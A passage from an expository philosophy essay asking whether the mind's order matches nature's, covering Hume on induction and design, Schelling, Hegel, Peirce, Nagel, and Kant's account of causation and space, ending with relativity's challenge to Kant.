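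2. No demonstrative argument will do, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes. Something could fall from the clouds that looked just like snow but tasted of salt or burned like fire.
3. Every probable argument supposes that the future will resemble the past.
4. A probable argument that the future will resemble the past would therefore take for granted what it was meant to prove.
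5. So no argument takes us from the loaves we have eaten to the next one.

It's tempting to reply that relying on the past has always worked. But that is another fact about the past, and we would need step 3 to draw any conclusion from it about tomorrow. Nor does it help to mention the bread's hidden constitution. We would still have to assume that the same look will go with the same constitution next time. (Philosophers have since disputed step 3 in particular, and John Stuart Mill turned its supposition into a principle, the uniformity of nature.)

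Hume gave two more arguments that we don't draw conclusions from experience by reasoning. Infants learn to avoid candle flames, and an argument that philosophers can't find is hardly what convinced them. This is a good point about where the belief comes from, but there could still be a good argument for it that the infant doesn't know. He also observed that we draw conclusions from a hundred cases that we wouldn't draw from one, even if all the cases are exactly alike. If we were reasoning, he thought, we would learn as much from the first case, just as a geometer learns as much from one circle as from all of them. This argument seems weaker, because a hundred trials can give us evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke, and a single trial can't.

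### Custom and instinct

Hume thought these beliefs come from custom, or habit, rather than from reasoning. After we have often found flame and heat together, seeing a flame makes us think of heat. Because the flame is really in front of us, the thought is unusually vivid and steady, and Hume held that believing in the heat is simply having a thought of this kind. He thought we can't help forming such beliefs, just as we can't help feeling love towards someone who treats us well.

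The lecture notes *Hume Enquiry V.i, IX* explain that, for Hume, we also form more general habits. These may answer the worry that habit is too crude to account for science, where a single careful experiment can be enough. Once we have seen that each piece of granite behaves like other granite, and each fire like other fires, we come to expect this of any kind of thing, so one trial of a new substance may satisfy us. Careful people who have often found a hidden difference behind an apparent exception also get into the habit of looking for one.

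Hume concluded that there is "a kind of pre-established harmony" between our ideas and events in nature. He thought custom produces this harmony, although the powers that govern nature are "wholly unknown to us". The phrase came from Leibniz, who compared the soul and body to two clocks that keep the same time without affecting each other. In Hume's theory, however, events in nature keep shaping our expectations. If flames became cold, we would be surprised at first but would eventually stop expecting heat. Only our tendency to form habits has to exist beforehand. Hume remarked that people who enjoy finding purposes in nature would have plenty to admire here. He may have been joking, since he attacked the argument from nature's order to a designer in his later *Dialogues*.

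He also thought it fitting that we form these expectations by instinct. We couldn't survive without them, and reason is slow, absent in early infancy and often mistaken, so it is safer to leave the task to "some instinct or mechanical tendency". Just as we use our limbs without knowing about the muscles and nerves that move them, our thoughts can follow the course of nature without our knowing the forces behind it. Hume was writing more than a century before Darwin's account of natural selection, so he could appeal only to nature's "wisdom" to explain why we have such an instinct.

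### A match of sequence

If Hume is right, a mind can learn from nature without working at all as nature does. On his account, the mind forms expectations by habit, but habit isn't what makes water boil. Their structures match only in that the idea of heat follows the idea of flame, as heat follows flame. The mind doesn't need to understand why this happens. In an example from the lecture notes, someone who heard a church bell every time they opened their front door would come to expect it, even if they could find nothing that connected the two.

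Hume's account still requires the kinds we sort things into to match the kinds in nature. Custom makes us expect similar effects from things that seem similar, but any two things are similar in some ways and not in others. Hume said that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Our habits will serve us well only if the similarities we notice are often the ones that matter for predicting effects. Hume wrote of the similarity that nature has placed among objects, but he didn't explain why we should be good at noticing the similarities that matter.

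His argument about survival, like Hartle's, covers simple expectations about things like food and fire, but not the law of gravitation. A useful instinct can also mislead us. For example, Hume says we instinctively take what we see to be external objects themselves, a belief he thinks "the slightest philosophy" is enough to refute. He later wrote that the instinct behind induction, too, "may be fallacious and deceitful".

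The main limitation of Hume's appeal to custom is that it explains why we believe the next loaf will nourish us but gives us no reason to think it will. Descartes, too, could show at most that we can't help believing what we clearly perceive. But he needed this to guarantee that such beliefs are true, and Hume never claimed to have a guarantee.

### May Hume call the harmony a fact?

Hume said that we *find* our thoughts following the same course as nature. He could remember that his own expectations had usually come true. But his claim covered all humans, including people he had never met, and by his own argument no reasoning could justify extending it to them. Nor could reasoning show that the harmony would continue.

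Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that the mind is only ever aware of its own perceptions, and so can't compare them with external objects. If so, he could check whether his expectations matched his later perceptions, but not whether they matched a world beyond them.

On a naturalist reading, Hume is entitled to speak of the harmony anyway. He was studying human beings as part of nature, as one might study dogs. He found that our beliefs about the future don't come from argument, but he didn't conclude that we should give them up. He wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Long experience had given him the habit of believing that fire burns, and he could believe in the harmony for the same reason. He was using induction to study induction, much as we use our eyes to study eyes. This would be circular if he were trying to prove that induction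 is reliable, but he was only describing how it works.

This is probably the best way to read him. It fits his view that Descartes's doubt, if anyone could really achieve it, would be incurable, because we could escape it only by using the faculties we were doubting. It also explains how he could criticise some beliefs that come naturally to us. One question in the lecture notes is what right he had to condemn people who believe reports of miracles, if such beliefs are unavoidable. A naturalist can answer that we use some habits to correct others, as the man in Bacon's temple did when he asked about the drowned. But we decide which habits to trust by how well they have worked, so this answer won't help anyone who wonders whether past success is a guide to the future. Hume said that he was quite satisfied on this point as someone who had to act, but that as a philosopher he still wanted to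 know the foundation of the inference. He put the problem to the public, but admitted that he had "small hopes of obtaining a solution".

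## Does nature do anything like reasoning?

On Hume's account, we can learn from nature even if nothing in it works as our minds do. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, believed nearly the opposite. They taught that reason, or *logos*, pervades all matter and shapes it from within, and identified this reason with God. They saw human reason as a portion of it, so someone who works out why the seasons follow one another is using a small share of what makes them do so. If the Stoics were right, nature would work exactly as our minds do, and it would hardly be surprising that we can understand it. What evidence could there be for this?

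### The argument from design

People usually pointed to nature's order. Hume examined this evidence in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which appeared in 1779, three years after his death. One of the speakers, Cleanthes, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nature fits means to ends everywhere, as it fits legs for walking.
2. Houses and watches show the same fitting of means to ends.
3. In our experience, their order comes from minds. Pieces of steel thrown together never arrange themselves into a watch.
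4. Like effects have like causes.
5. So the cause of nature's order is something like a human mind, though much greater.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that nature itself thinks, as the Stoics claimed. A watch comes from a mind but doesn't think, so the argument would show at most that nature and our minds have a common source, as Descartes believed.

The sceptic Philo replies that an analogy gets weaker as the things compared become less alike. If we have seen that blood circulates in some people, we can be sure that it circulates in others. If we had seen it only in frogs and fishes, we could strongly presume that it circulates in people, but we couldn't be sure. Some thinkers inferred that sap circulates in plants, and experiments showed that they were wrong. A universe is far less like a house than a plant is like a frog, so the analogy between a universe and a house is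 even weaker.

He also objects to choosing thought as the model. Thought is one cause among many, along with heat, cold and attraction, and as far as we know it operates only in a few creatures on one planet. "What peculiar privilege has this little agitation of the brain", he asks, that we should model the whole universe on it? He compares this to trying to learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow.

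Cleanthes answers that one could object to Copernicus in the same way, since nobody has seen other earths move. Philo replies that we have, because the Moon and Venus are other earths. Galileo took great trouble to show that the Moon resembles the Earth before anyone applied conclusions about one to the other. So we may reason from one part of nature to others if we check that they are alike. We can't make this check for the origin of the universe, because there is only one universe and nobody saw it begin.

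Cleanthes has a better reply. If books grew and reproduced like plants, and you found a library of them full of beautiful reasoning, you probably wouldn't doubt that they ultimately came from a mind. This shows that something can grow naturally and still be evidence of thought. But we would recognise the reasoning in such a book by following it from premises to conclusions, and we can't do that with an eye, even though an eye is at least as intricate as a book.

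Philo then offers rival models. The world might be an animal with God as its soul, which he says nearly all the theists of antiquity believed. Cleanthes points out that the world has no sense organs and no seat of thought, and so looks more like a vegetable. Philo agrees and argues that if it looks more like a vegetable than a watch, then by Cleanthes's own rule it probably grew, perhaps from a comet that some older world shed as a seed. On a planet of spiders, it would seem obvious that a giant spider had spun the universe from its belly. Philo tells these stories, which he doesn't believe, to show that "like effects, like causes" supports several incompatible accounts. If anything, experience favours growth over design, since we often see reasoning creatures come from generation and never see generation come from reason.

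Philo's remaining objection to every theory that explains nature's order by a mind is that the mind's order needs explaining too. If the world's arrangement requires a cause, so does the same arrangement in God's ideas. Saying that God has a rational faculty explains no more than saying that bread nourishes us because it has a nutritive faculty. Cleanthes protests that we can explain something without explaining its cause. Philo accepts this when the cause is more general than the effect. For example, gravitation explains tides, orbits and falling stones, even if nothing explains gravitation. But he sees no progress in explaining one particular order by another that is just as puzzling.

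He also sketches a way for order to arise without a mind. If matter keeps moving long enough, it will fall into many arrangements, and those that happen to hold together will last. Cleanthes asks why we then have two eyes when we could survive with one, and Philo admits that the hypothesis is incomplete. (Darwin later filled much of this gap for living things.)

At the end of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Philo concedes that whatever causes the order in the universe probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence". But he thinks the rotting of a turnip probably bears a remote analogy to human thought too. An analogy this loose gives us no reason to think that causes work as reasons do.

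### Schelling and Hegel on mind in nature

In 1797 the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, who did not think that a mind had built nature from outside, wrote that nature should be visible spirit, and spirit invisible nature. Thomson calls the passage one of Schelling's most famous and most ambiguous. Closer To Truth's *Schelling's Nature, Spirit, and the Identity of Mind* interprets it as describing nature as an activity that organises itself. On this reading, nature has something like mind in it from the start, though unconscious, and develops in stages until it becomes aware of itself in human beings.

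One of Schelling's reasons was the ancient principle that like is known by like. *The Re-Emergence of Schelling* (Footnotes2Plato, 2012) quotes the line "What in us knows is the same as what is known." The argument seems to be that we know nature, that a mind could not know something wholly unlike itself, and that nature must therefore be mind in another form. But a mind might share only an order with what it knows, as Leibniz's equation does with a circle. Schelling also inherits Spinoza's difficulty about stones, since he has to explain why a geologist has knowledge and a rock does not. He could say that rocks belong to a lower stage, but then the geologist's knowledge comes from whatever the higher stage adds, not from the mind that geologists and rocks share.

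Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel saw that calling nature "thought" might suggest that stones are conscious. In a passage that *Hegel on Kant* reproduces, he says that we would have to call nature "the system of unconscious thought", and he suggests the term "thought-form" to prevent misunderstanding. His *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences (1830) Part One* uses lightning to illustrate what he meant by *objective thought*. The senses show us only individual flashes, so we have to reflect to discover what lightning is in general. Yet what we discover is the nature of lightning, not a fact about ourselves. Hegel concluded that the universal, which only thought can grasp, is what is "essential, inward, and true" in the thing.

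Hegel may well be right that laws and kinds are in things even though we need thought to find them. Mind and world would then match in structure and in kinds, but it wouldn't follow that things are themselves like thought, just as needing a telescope to see Saturn's rings doesn't make the rings like a telescope. To establish a match of operation, Hegel would also have to show that one natural fact follows from another as one concept follows from another. His larger system tries to show this, but he says that no proof is possible in these introductory sections and asks readers to check his account of thinking against their own thinking.

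### Peirce on laws as habits

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American scientist and logician, wanted a theory of this kind that observation could test. He sketched one in essays of 1891 and 1892, which were reprinted after his death in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). He called it a "Schelling-fashioned idealism" and joked that he must have caught the germ as a boy, growing up near Emerson and other admirers of Schelling.

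Nobody asks for a special explanation when a coin lands sometimes heads and sometimes tails, but we want to know why if it lands heads every time. Peirce thought the same goes for the laws of nature. A law is a uniformity, and so is "par excellence the thing that wants a reason". In his view, physicists who treat the basic laws as ultimate facts are refusing to explain what most needs explaining.

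Peirce also had a practical motive. Physicists then knew little about atoms, and he guessed that there might be trillions of possible theories, each taking about half a century to test. If we knew how laws come about, we might know which ones to expect, and so whether to bother testing, for example, a force that weakens with the seventh power of the distance. Brioschi (2014), in *Peirce's "Fundamental Abduction"*, quotes him recalling in 1898 that this problem had led him into metaphysics. She also connects his cosmology with his account of how scientists guess.

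Peirce thought that the laws of nature evolved in the way mental habits form. Once a feeling has arisen in a certain way, it arises more easily in that way again, and this is how a habit develops. Mental habits are never exact. They only make something more likely, whereas a physical law, as physicists understand it, fixes precisely what happens. If mental habits were exact, Peirce thought, thinking would "crystallize" and we could form no new ones. He rejected materialism because it leaves it as a brute fact that certain mechanisms feel. He preferred to treat the mental law as basic and physical laws as very old habits, and he called matter "effete mind", meaning mind that has grown rigid.

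On this theory, in the infinitely distant past there was a chaos of feeling with no regularity. By chance, a slight tendency to repeat appeared. Other accidents vanished, but this one strengthened itself, and from it grew space, time, matter and their laws. In the infinitely distant future, no chance will be left. We live in between, so laws hold very nearly but not perfectly.

A later piece of mathematics, the Pólya urn, shows how something like a law could grow out of chance. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back with another of the same colour. Red and blue are equally likely on the first draw, but if it is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After ten reds in a row it is 11/12. In the long run the proportion of red balls settles to a fixed value, which at the start is equally likely to be anything between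 0 and 1. Someone who came across the urn after many draws would find a stable ratio and might take it for a constant of nature.

However, the urn behaves like this only because we follow a fixed rule each time we draw. Peirce's tendency to take habits looks like a fixed rule too, which would leave one law unexplained. He held that this tendency could itself have grown from a tiny accidental beginning. The theory's most serious difficulty is probably that, in a world without any regularity, there is no reason for a tendency that exists at one moment to exist at the next, let alone to grow.

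Peirce also argued from variety. According to the determinists he opposed, the state of a system at any moment consists of six numbers for each particle, three for position and three for velocity. The laws fix how these numbers change, and there are always equally many of them, so all the variety in the world must have been there from the start, in "one dose". Yet animals, languages and the Earth seem to have become more complex, and Peirce inferred that chance keeps adding something new. A determinist can reply that a system may look more complicated without anything having been added, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. That seems right, though it leaves the original arrangement unexplained. It's not obvious that Peirce does better, since he leaves each chance event unexplained.

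Peirce said that nobody should accept the theory until it could explain the laws of motion and the three dimensions of space "with mathematical clearness and precision". He reported that he had worked out many of its consequences and that they agreed remarkably well with observation. But he admitted that his strongest reason had to stay private for the time being, and he didn't set out the consequences in these essays, so the theory did not meet his own standard.

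Peirce's view would also be false if laws held exactly, but no measurement could show that they do. Peirce, who had spent years making precise measurements, said that ordinary determinations of physical constants were about as accurate as an upholsterer's measurements of carpets. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have observed exact laws. It isn't evidence that the laws are inexact, since the discrepancies tend to shrink as instruments improve, as we would expect if the instruments were at fault. Signs that laws were looser in the past would be better evidence. Physicists have looked for slow changes in the constants of nature and have found none that they generally accept. Quantum mechanics did bring chance into physics, as Peirce would have hoped, but its probabilities obey exact rules.

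### Nagel's natural teleology

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel revived the idea that mind is no accident in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He begins with two facts, that nature has an order minds can grasp and that it has produced minds that grasp some of it. He holds that "[t]he intelligibility of the universe is no accident" (quoted in The Threepenny Review) and that it is part of the reason things are as they are.

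Lecture notes on *Mind and Cosmos* explain why neither theism nor the standard evolutionary account satisfies Nagel. Theism puts the source of intelligibility outside the world, so it doesn't explain how beings like us fit into the world. The evolutionary account does place us in the world, but Nagel thinks it gives too little reassurance that we can trust our reasoning. He wants an explanation from within nature that makes life and reason unsurprising. According to *Notes on Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, he proposes to treat mental and physical properties as necessarily related properties of the same things, and to add teleological laws, which concern where processes lead.

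Suppose a molecule on the early Earth can react in two ways, each with a probability of one half according to physics. Only the first way leads, much later, to living things. A teleological law would make the first way more likely *because* it leads to life. Nobody has to intend the result, so Nagel's idea doesn't require God. But if the law raised the probability to 0.6, chemists who observed enough of these reactions would find that the physics was wrong. The bias would have to be large enough to make minds likely, yet small or rare enough that nobody has noticed it. Nagel offers the idea as a possibility and doesn't propose a specific, testable law.

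Nagel's book had a hostile reception. Even a sympathetic article in the *Guardian* called it "the most despised science book of 2012" (NYU Law Magazine, 2013). Some critics feared that it would help opponents of evolution, but that has no bearing on whether it is true. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, made a more important objection. Nagel assumes that facts as remarkable as life and consciousness must have been likely to come about, and Sober sees no reason to accept this. We can often explain things that were unlikely. Most heavy smokers don't die of lung cancer, but smoking still explains the deaths of many who do.

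Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, considers how Nagel's defenders might answer his early critics. Thomas points out that Nagel's view is a kind of naturalism. It opposes the philosophical claim, extrapolated from the success of the sciences, that they can explain everything by reduction, but it doesn't oppose the sciences themselves. This is a fair answer to the charge that Nagel attacks science, but it doesn't answer Sober. Nagel could say that a series of unlikely accidents explains how minds arose without explaining why the universe was able to produce them. But an ability to produce minds is much less than a disposition to do so, and only the disposition requires new laws. Nagel published a brief restatement, which NYU Law's *Thomas Nagel discusses his recent book, Mind and Cosmos* records, but left most of the criticism unanswered.

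Philo's objection applies here too. Saying that nature produces minds because it is disposed to produce them sounds very like saying that bread nourishes because it has a nutritive faculty. Nagel could reply that he is looking for a general law, which is the sort of cause Philo allows. But then the law should explain something besides the minds that led him to propose it. Even if he is right, it wouldn't follow that the rest of nature reasons, because a thing can be disposed to produce something it isn't, as an apple tree is disposed to produce apples.

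### Causes and reasons

An inference from premises to a conclusion can be mistaken, but an event can't be mistaken in producing its effects, so causes don't work as reasons do in this respect. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it, but the lorry makes no error in wetting the street. If a flame is too small to boil a pot of water, neither the flame nor the laws of heat have made a mistake. Descartes observed that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature just as exactly as a good one. It is wrong only by the standards of people who want to know the time. Peirce's inexact habits don't change this, because a particle that strays from its usual path breaks a pattern without making a mistake.

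Reasons are also general. If the wet street is a reason for me to believe that it rained, it is a reason for anyone else with the same evidence, and we can discuss how good a reason it is. We can even reason from things that aren't true. For example, we can correctly infer that if the Moon were twice as far away, the Earth would pull on it a quarter as strongly. The inference is sound even though the Moon isn't there, but a Moon that we only suppose to be there can't raise tides.

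A reason can still be a cause. I may believe that it rained *because* I believe that the street is wet, and my reasoning presumably happens through causes in my brain. So one part of nature certainly reasons. But the Stoics' view required the seasons to reason too.

A process that has the form of an inference may not be reasoning, because the rule it seems to follow can depend on how we describe it. When a pipe has two valves in a row, water comes out only if the first is open *and* the second is open, so the pipe seems to apply the logical rule for "and". But the water stops if the first valve is closed *or* the second is closed, and described that way, the same pipe seems to apply the rule for "or". Nothing about the pipe makes either one the rule it follows. We chose the rule when we decided what to count as a "yes". Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a person follows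 one rule and not another, but people can at least notice that they have broken a rule and take back what they said.

To gain knowledge of nature, our inferences have to lead us from truths about it to further truths, and they can do so even if the things we are thinking about infer nothing. Reasoning as other people do helps us follow their arguments or guess what they will decide. But Philo points out that age, weather, food, company and books all affect how a person thinks, and that nobody thinks in exactly the same way twice. Although other people reason, we predict their behaviour much less well than the Moon's.

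## Does the mind give nature its order?

Hume doubted that anyone could say what entitles us to expect the next loaf to nourish us. Immanuel Kant thought philosophers had failed to answer because they all assumed that our knowledge must conform to objects. In the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he proposed supposing instead that objects must conform to our knowledge. He compared this to the move made by Copernicus, who had made little progress while assuming that the stars revolved around the spectator, and so tried making the spectator revolve instead.

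The reversal was meant to explain how we can know anything about objects before we meet them. Kant was sure that we do, in geometry for example, and he couldn't see how this was possible if our ideas had to depend on the objects. Such knowledge is easy to explain if we supply some of the order ourselves. The astronomer Arthur Eddington later imagined a zoologist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and announces that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The zoologist can safely predict that every future catch will fit the rule. For Kant, though, anything that slipped through our net would not be an object for us at all.

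He thought the mind supplies two things. Space and time are the forms in which our senses receive whatever they receive. The *categories* are basic concepts, such as quantity, substance and cause, which we use to combine what the senses give us. When I look at a house, in one of Kant's examples, I take in its parts and put them together as parts of one extended thing, and in doing so I use the category of quantity. A category with nothing given to the senses is only an empty form of thought. So the categories give us knowledge of *appearances*, meaning objects as we can experience them, and none of *things in themselves*, meaning things as they are apart from our way of knowing them. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains, scholars disagree about whether these are two sorts of object or one sort considered in two ways.)

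### The house and the ship

Kant discusses causation in the *Second Analogy*, a chapter of the same book, and begins with the house again. If I look from the roof down to the basement, I see the parts one after another, but nobody thinks the basement came into existence after the roof. When I watch a ship drift downstream, my perceptions also follow one another, but I take the succession to be in the thing I am watching. What entitles me to treat the two cases differently?

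1. Our perceptions always come one after another, whether or not the things we perceive do.
2. We can't perceive time itself, so we can't settle the matter by looking up when each state occurred.
3. To regard a succession as belonging to the object, we must therefore think of its order as fixed by something other than the order in which we happened to look.
4. Only a rule by which the later state had to follow from something in the earlier one would fix the order in this way.
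5. To think of such a rule is to think of a cause. So we can experience events only as having causes.

Hume thought that we first perceive events, then notice that some regularly follow others, and so get into the habit of expecting one after the other. If Kant is right, we already need the concept of cause to perceive the events. Kant added that we can draw from experience the principle that every event has a cause only because we put it there, and that if we had learned it from repetition, it would be as uncertain as any other generalisation.

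Arthur Schopenhauer objected that many events follow one another without being cause and effect, as when I leave my house and a tile then falls from the roof. But Kant needs only something in the earlier state of things, such as a loose nail, to have caused the fall. It doesn't have to be my leaving.

P. F. Strawson raised a more serious objection in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966). If the ship was upstream first and I see it throughout, my perceptions have to come in that order, because the ship's positions produce them. But it doesn't follow that the ship itself had to go downstream, and Strawson called this inference "a non sequitur of numbing grossness".

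Kant's defenders answer that he was asking how we can tell that the succession is in the object, and that we tell by relying on what we know about ships and currents. We do work this way. A passenger in a station who wonders which of two trains has started to move looks for something whose behaviour is already familiar. But this shows only that we need many regularities, not that every event has a cause. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in the earlier state of a radioactive atom determines when it decays, yet physicists can still tell that the decay came before the click of the counter.

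### Three ways for concepts to fit nature

In the Transcendental Deduction, Kant argues that the categories apply to everything we can experience. Near the end, he asks how concepts that don't come from nature could agree with it. He considers three explanations and compares each to a theory about how living things begin. Sandford explains the biology in *Spontaneous generation*.

- **Experience produces the categories.** Kant compares this to spontaneous generation, the supposed birth of worms from a compost heap. He rejects it because the categories are a priori, and a priori concepts can't come from experience any more than life can come from something lifeless.
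- **The categories make experience possible.** This is Kant's own view. He compares it to *epigenesis*, the theory that an embryo is a newly formed organism.
- **A creator implanted the categories in us and arranged for them to agree with the laws of nature.** Kant calls this a "preformation-system", after the theory that the embryo exists ready-made and only has to grow. In 1674 Nicolas Malebranche had suggested that God made all embryos at the beginning of the world, one encased inside another.

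The third explanation sounds like Leibniz's pre-established harmony, but Vanzo argues in *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories* that Kant's arguments against innate concepts apply better to the German philosopher Crusius. Kant complained that once we allow implanted dispositions, there is no limit to how many we might assume. His main objection was that the categories would lose their necessity. Suppose God made me so that I can't see water freeze without thinking that something made it freeze. I could then say only that I can't think otherwise, not that the freezing had to follow from the cold. "This is exactly what the sceptic most desires", Kant wrote, and nobody could argue with a person who claimed not to feel the compulsion.

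This seems right as a criticism of Descartes, who ended up with beliefs that he couldn't doubt and needed God to make them true. But it doesn't show that the preformation theory is false. If a creator really had matched our concepts to nature, the cold really would make the water freeze, and our belief that it did would be true. We just wouldn't be in a position to know it. (The zoologist Konrad Lorenz later gave natural selection the creator's job.)

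The objection may also apply to Kant's own view. He admits that we can't explain why we have just these categories, or why space and time are our only forms of intuition. According to Vanzo, Kant thought that we acquire the categories, and that we form the concept of substance, for example, by reflecting on our own judgements, in many of which we say something about a subject. But he also thought that whatever makes us form these concepts and no others is innate. So it looks as if he too should say only that we are so constituted that we can't think otherwise.

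Kant can reply that on the preformation theory our concepts could stop fitting nature while experience went on as before, so we would feel the same compulsion but be wrong. On his own theory that can't happen, because anything that didn't fit the categories would never become an object of experience. This necessity holds only as long as there are minds like ours having experience, but it is more than a feeling. However, the reply depends on the argument about the ship, so it has the same weaknesses.

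Kant may also have left out another explanation. Westphal, in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories* (2021), says that "constituting" an object could mean producing the object, or at least its main features, or it could mean meeting the conditions without which we couldn't recognise anything *as* an object. He thinks that Kant's deduction needs only the second meaning, and so doesn't depend on Kant's doctrine that we know only appearances.

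If Westphal is right, we can use the categories only in an orderly world, but they don't create its order. Kant could then show that any world we experience has a causal order, and so matches the structure of our thought, but not that this order comes from us. Why the world has it would again be an open question.

### More laws than anyone could learn

Even if the mind supplies the causal order, it doesn't supply the particular laws that scientists look for. Kant himself said that although these laws are all subject to the categories, we can't derive them from the categories and have to learn them from experience. For example, the category of cause implies that something makes water freeze, but we need a thermometer to find out that it freezes at 0°C.

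Interpreters disagree about how much Kant meant the *Second Analogy* to establish. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, challenges the usual assumption that Kant saw a real difference between a weak principle, that every event has some cause, and a strong one, that a universal law governs the production of every event. Vatansever (2018) describes a similar dispute, in which Gerd Buchdahl reads Kant as answering only Hume's doubts about causation, while Michael Friedman thinks he was also answering the problem of induction. Henry Allison, in *Causality and causal laws in Kant*, criticises Friedman's account and observes that Kant consistently denied that ordinary empirical laws follow from the principle of causality alone.

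The strong principle would still not be enough for science. Suppose that whether a pond freezes depends on fifty features, each either present or absent, which makes 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Suppose also that each combination has its own law and that no pattern connects these laws, so we can't infer what happens in one case from what happens in others. Every freezing would have a cause, and the same combination would always give the same result. But at one combination per second, testing them all would take about 36 million years.

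Kant's categories give us a match of structure between mind and nature in a few very general respects, but they don't ensure a match of kinds or of capacity. Kant knew of this gap. He had argued in 1781 that if things had nothing in common, we couldn't form any empirical concepts and so would have no experience. That requires some similarity, but perhaps only enough to tell ponds from trees. Hartle similarly concludes that the universe must be comprehensible enough for creatures like us to function.

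Kant returned to the problem in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Sometimes we already have a general concept or law and only have to apply it, as when a doctor recognises measles. He called this *determining* judgement. At other times we have the particular cases and have to look for something general that covers them, which he called *reflecting* judgement. He thought that in this search we have to treat nature as if some understanding, though not our own, had given it laws that suit our powers of knowing. He called this supposed suitability the *purposiveness* of nature.

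In practice it amounts to a few maxims that scientists had long followed: nature takes the shortest way, it makes no leaps, and its many laws fall under a few principles. In a draft of his introduction, Kant wrote that Linnaeus, who classified minerals as well as plants and animals, could hardly have hoped to construct a system if he had feared that a stone he called granite might differ internally from every other stone that looked like it. Locke had this worry about antimony and sulphur. Kant had earlier praised chemists for reducing all salts to two kinds, acid and alkaline, and then trying to trace both to a single basic material.

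Kant insisted that the principle is a rule we give ourselves for studying nature, not one we prescribe to nature. Mensch (2013), in *Kant's Organicism*, remarks that Kant's successors mostly ignored this caution. Schelling, for example, held that nature was visible spirit. But inquiry may not need the principle. If I have lost my keys, I can search the house without assuming that they are in it. I only need to think that they might be, and that searching elsewhere would be hopeless. Likewise, a chemist can look for a simple law with no opinion about whether one exists.

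I think Kant could accept most of this. He wanted a principle to guide our search, and he left open how far nature's suitability extends. He adds that we can't search at random, because endlessly many classifications fit the stones we have seen, and we need the maxims to decide which to try first. But then he doesn't explain why the search succeeds. He wrote that when we find several laws united under one, we are pleased, as if by a lucky accident. So on Kant's theory, the causal order of experience isn't due to luck, but Newton may have been lucky to find one law for both tides and planets.

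### Could space be ours and the world's too?

Kant thought that, because space and time are forms of our own sensibility, things in themselves are not in space or time. H. A. Pistorius, an early reviewer, and later the philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg objected that this doesn't follow, because space might be both a form we bring to experience and a form things have without us. Trendelenburg asked about space and time, "what prevents them from being objective at the same time?" (translated by Specht in *F.A. Trendelenburg and the Neglected Alternative*). Trendelenburg thought Kant had hardly considered this possibility, which has become known as the *neglected alternative*.

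Trendelenburg had his own theory of how space and time could belong to both the mind and the world. He held that there is motion in the mind, as when we draw a line in thought, and also in the world, and that each generates a space. This would give mind and world a common source. The historian Kuno Fischer defended Kant, and the quarrel grew so bitter that Fischer wrote a work called *Anti-Trendelenburg*.

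One reply to Trendelenburg is that geometry must be necessarily true of everything in space, but if things in themselves were in space too, it would be true of them only by coincidence. He can accept this. We would still know that geometry is true of every object we can experience, because we supply the form of those objects, and it might also be true of other things without our knowing it.

Kant had a second argument for the view that we know only appearances. He thought that if we take the objects in space and time to be things in themselves, we can prove contradictory claims about them, such as that the world is limited in space and that it is not. The contradiction disappears if the world in space is only a series of possible experiences, which is never complete. The argument would rule out the neglected alternative if the proofs were good, but the proof that the world has no limits assumes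 that a finite world would have empty space around it. In the curved geometries that Einstein used, space itself can be finite without having an edge, like the surface of a globe, so there needn't be anything around it.

Rosefeldt's *Subject-Dependence and Trendelenburg's Gap* sets out the usual objection, that Kant's argument supports only the claim that we can never *know* whether things in themselves are spatial. That seems right, and it applies to the categories too. Kant wrote that things in themselves would conform to laws of their own, even if nobody knew them, so he can't rule out that those laws resemble ours. He could stop denying that things in themselves share our order and still explain how we know that appearances are orderly. But we couldn't learn from that explanation whether our minds match a world beyond experience. The dispute continues, and Kornilaev's *Discussions on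 Subjectivity / Objectivity of Space and Time According to Kant* (2026) sorts the rival interpretations.

### When geometry gave way

Kant took the space of experience to be Euclidean, which means that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which they don't. This alone did not count against his view, since he had claimed that we can't experience objects in any other kind of space, not that denying Euclid's axioms was a contradiction.

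Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) threatened the view that the mind gives nature its order. Because gravity accelerates all materials equally, Einstein could treat it as a feature of space and time instead of as a force. In his theory, matter curves space, so Euclid's geometry is only approximately true. If we could measure the Earth's radius with ordinary rods, it would exceed the radius that Euclid's formula gives for the Earth's surface area by about a millimetre and a half. Nobody can do this, but the curvature also affects starlight. Light that grazes the Sun should bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice what it would if space were flat, and astronomers found roughly this amount during the eclipse of 1919. Later measurements with radio waves have confirmed the prediction very precisely.

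A follower of Kant could answer that Kant meant the space we can picture, which may still be Euclidean. But Kant's geometry was supposed to apply to the objects of physics, because they too are objects of possible experience. If it applies only to what we can picture, we can no longer use it to know anything in advance about starlight.

Hans Reichenbach drew a more general lesson in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920). To test any theory, we need principles that connect its mathematics with things we can observe. Each principle may seem evident on its own, but together they may imply something false, and then we have to give up at least one of them. Kant had assumed that this could never happen with the principles reason brings to experience. Reichenbach saw no reason to expect that, and thought relativity had shown otherwise.

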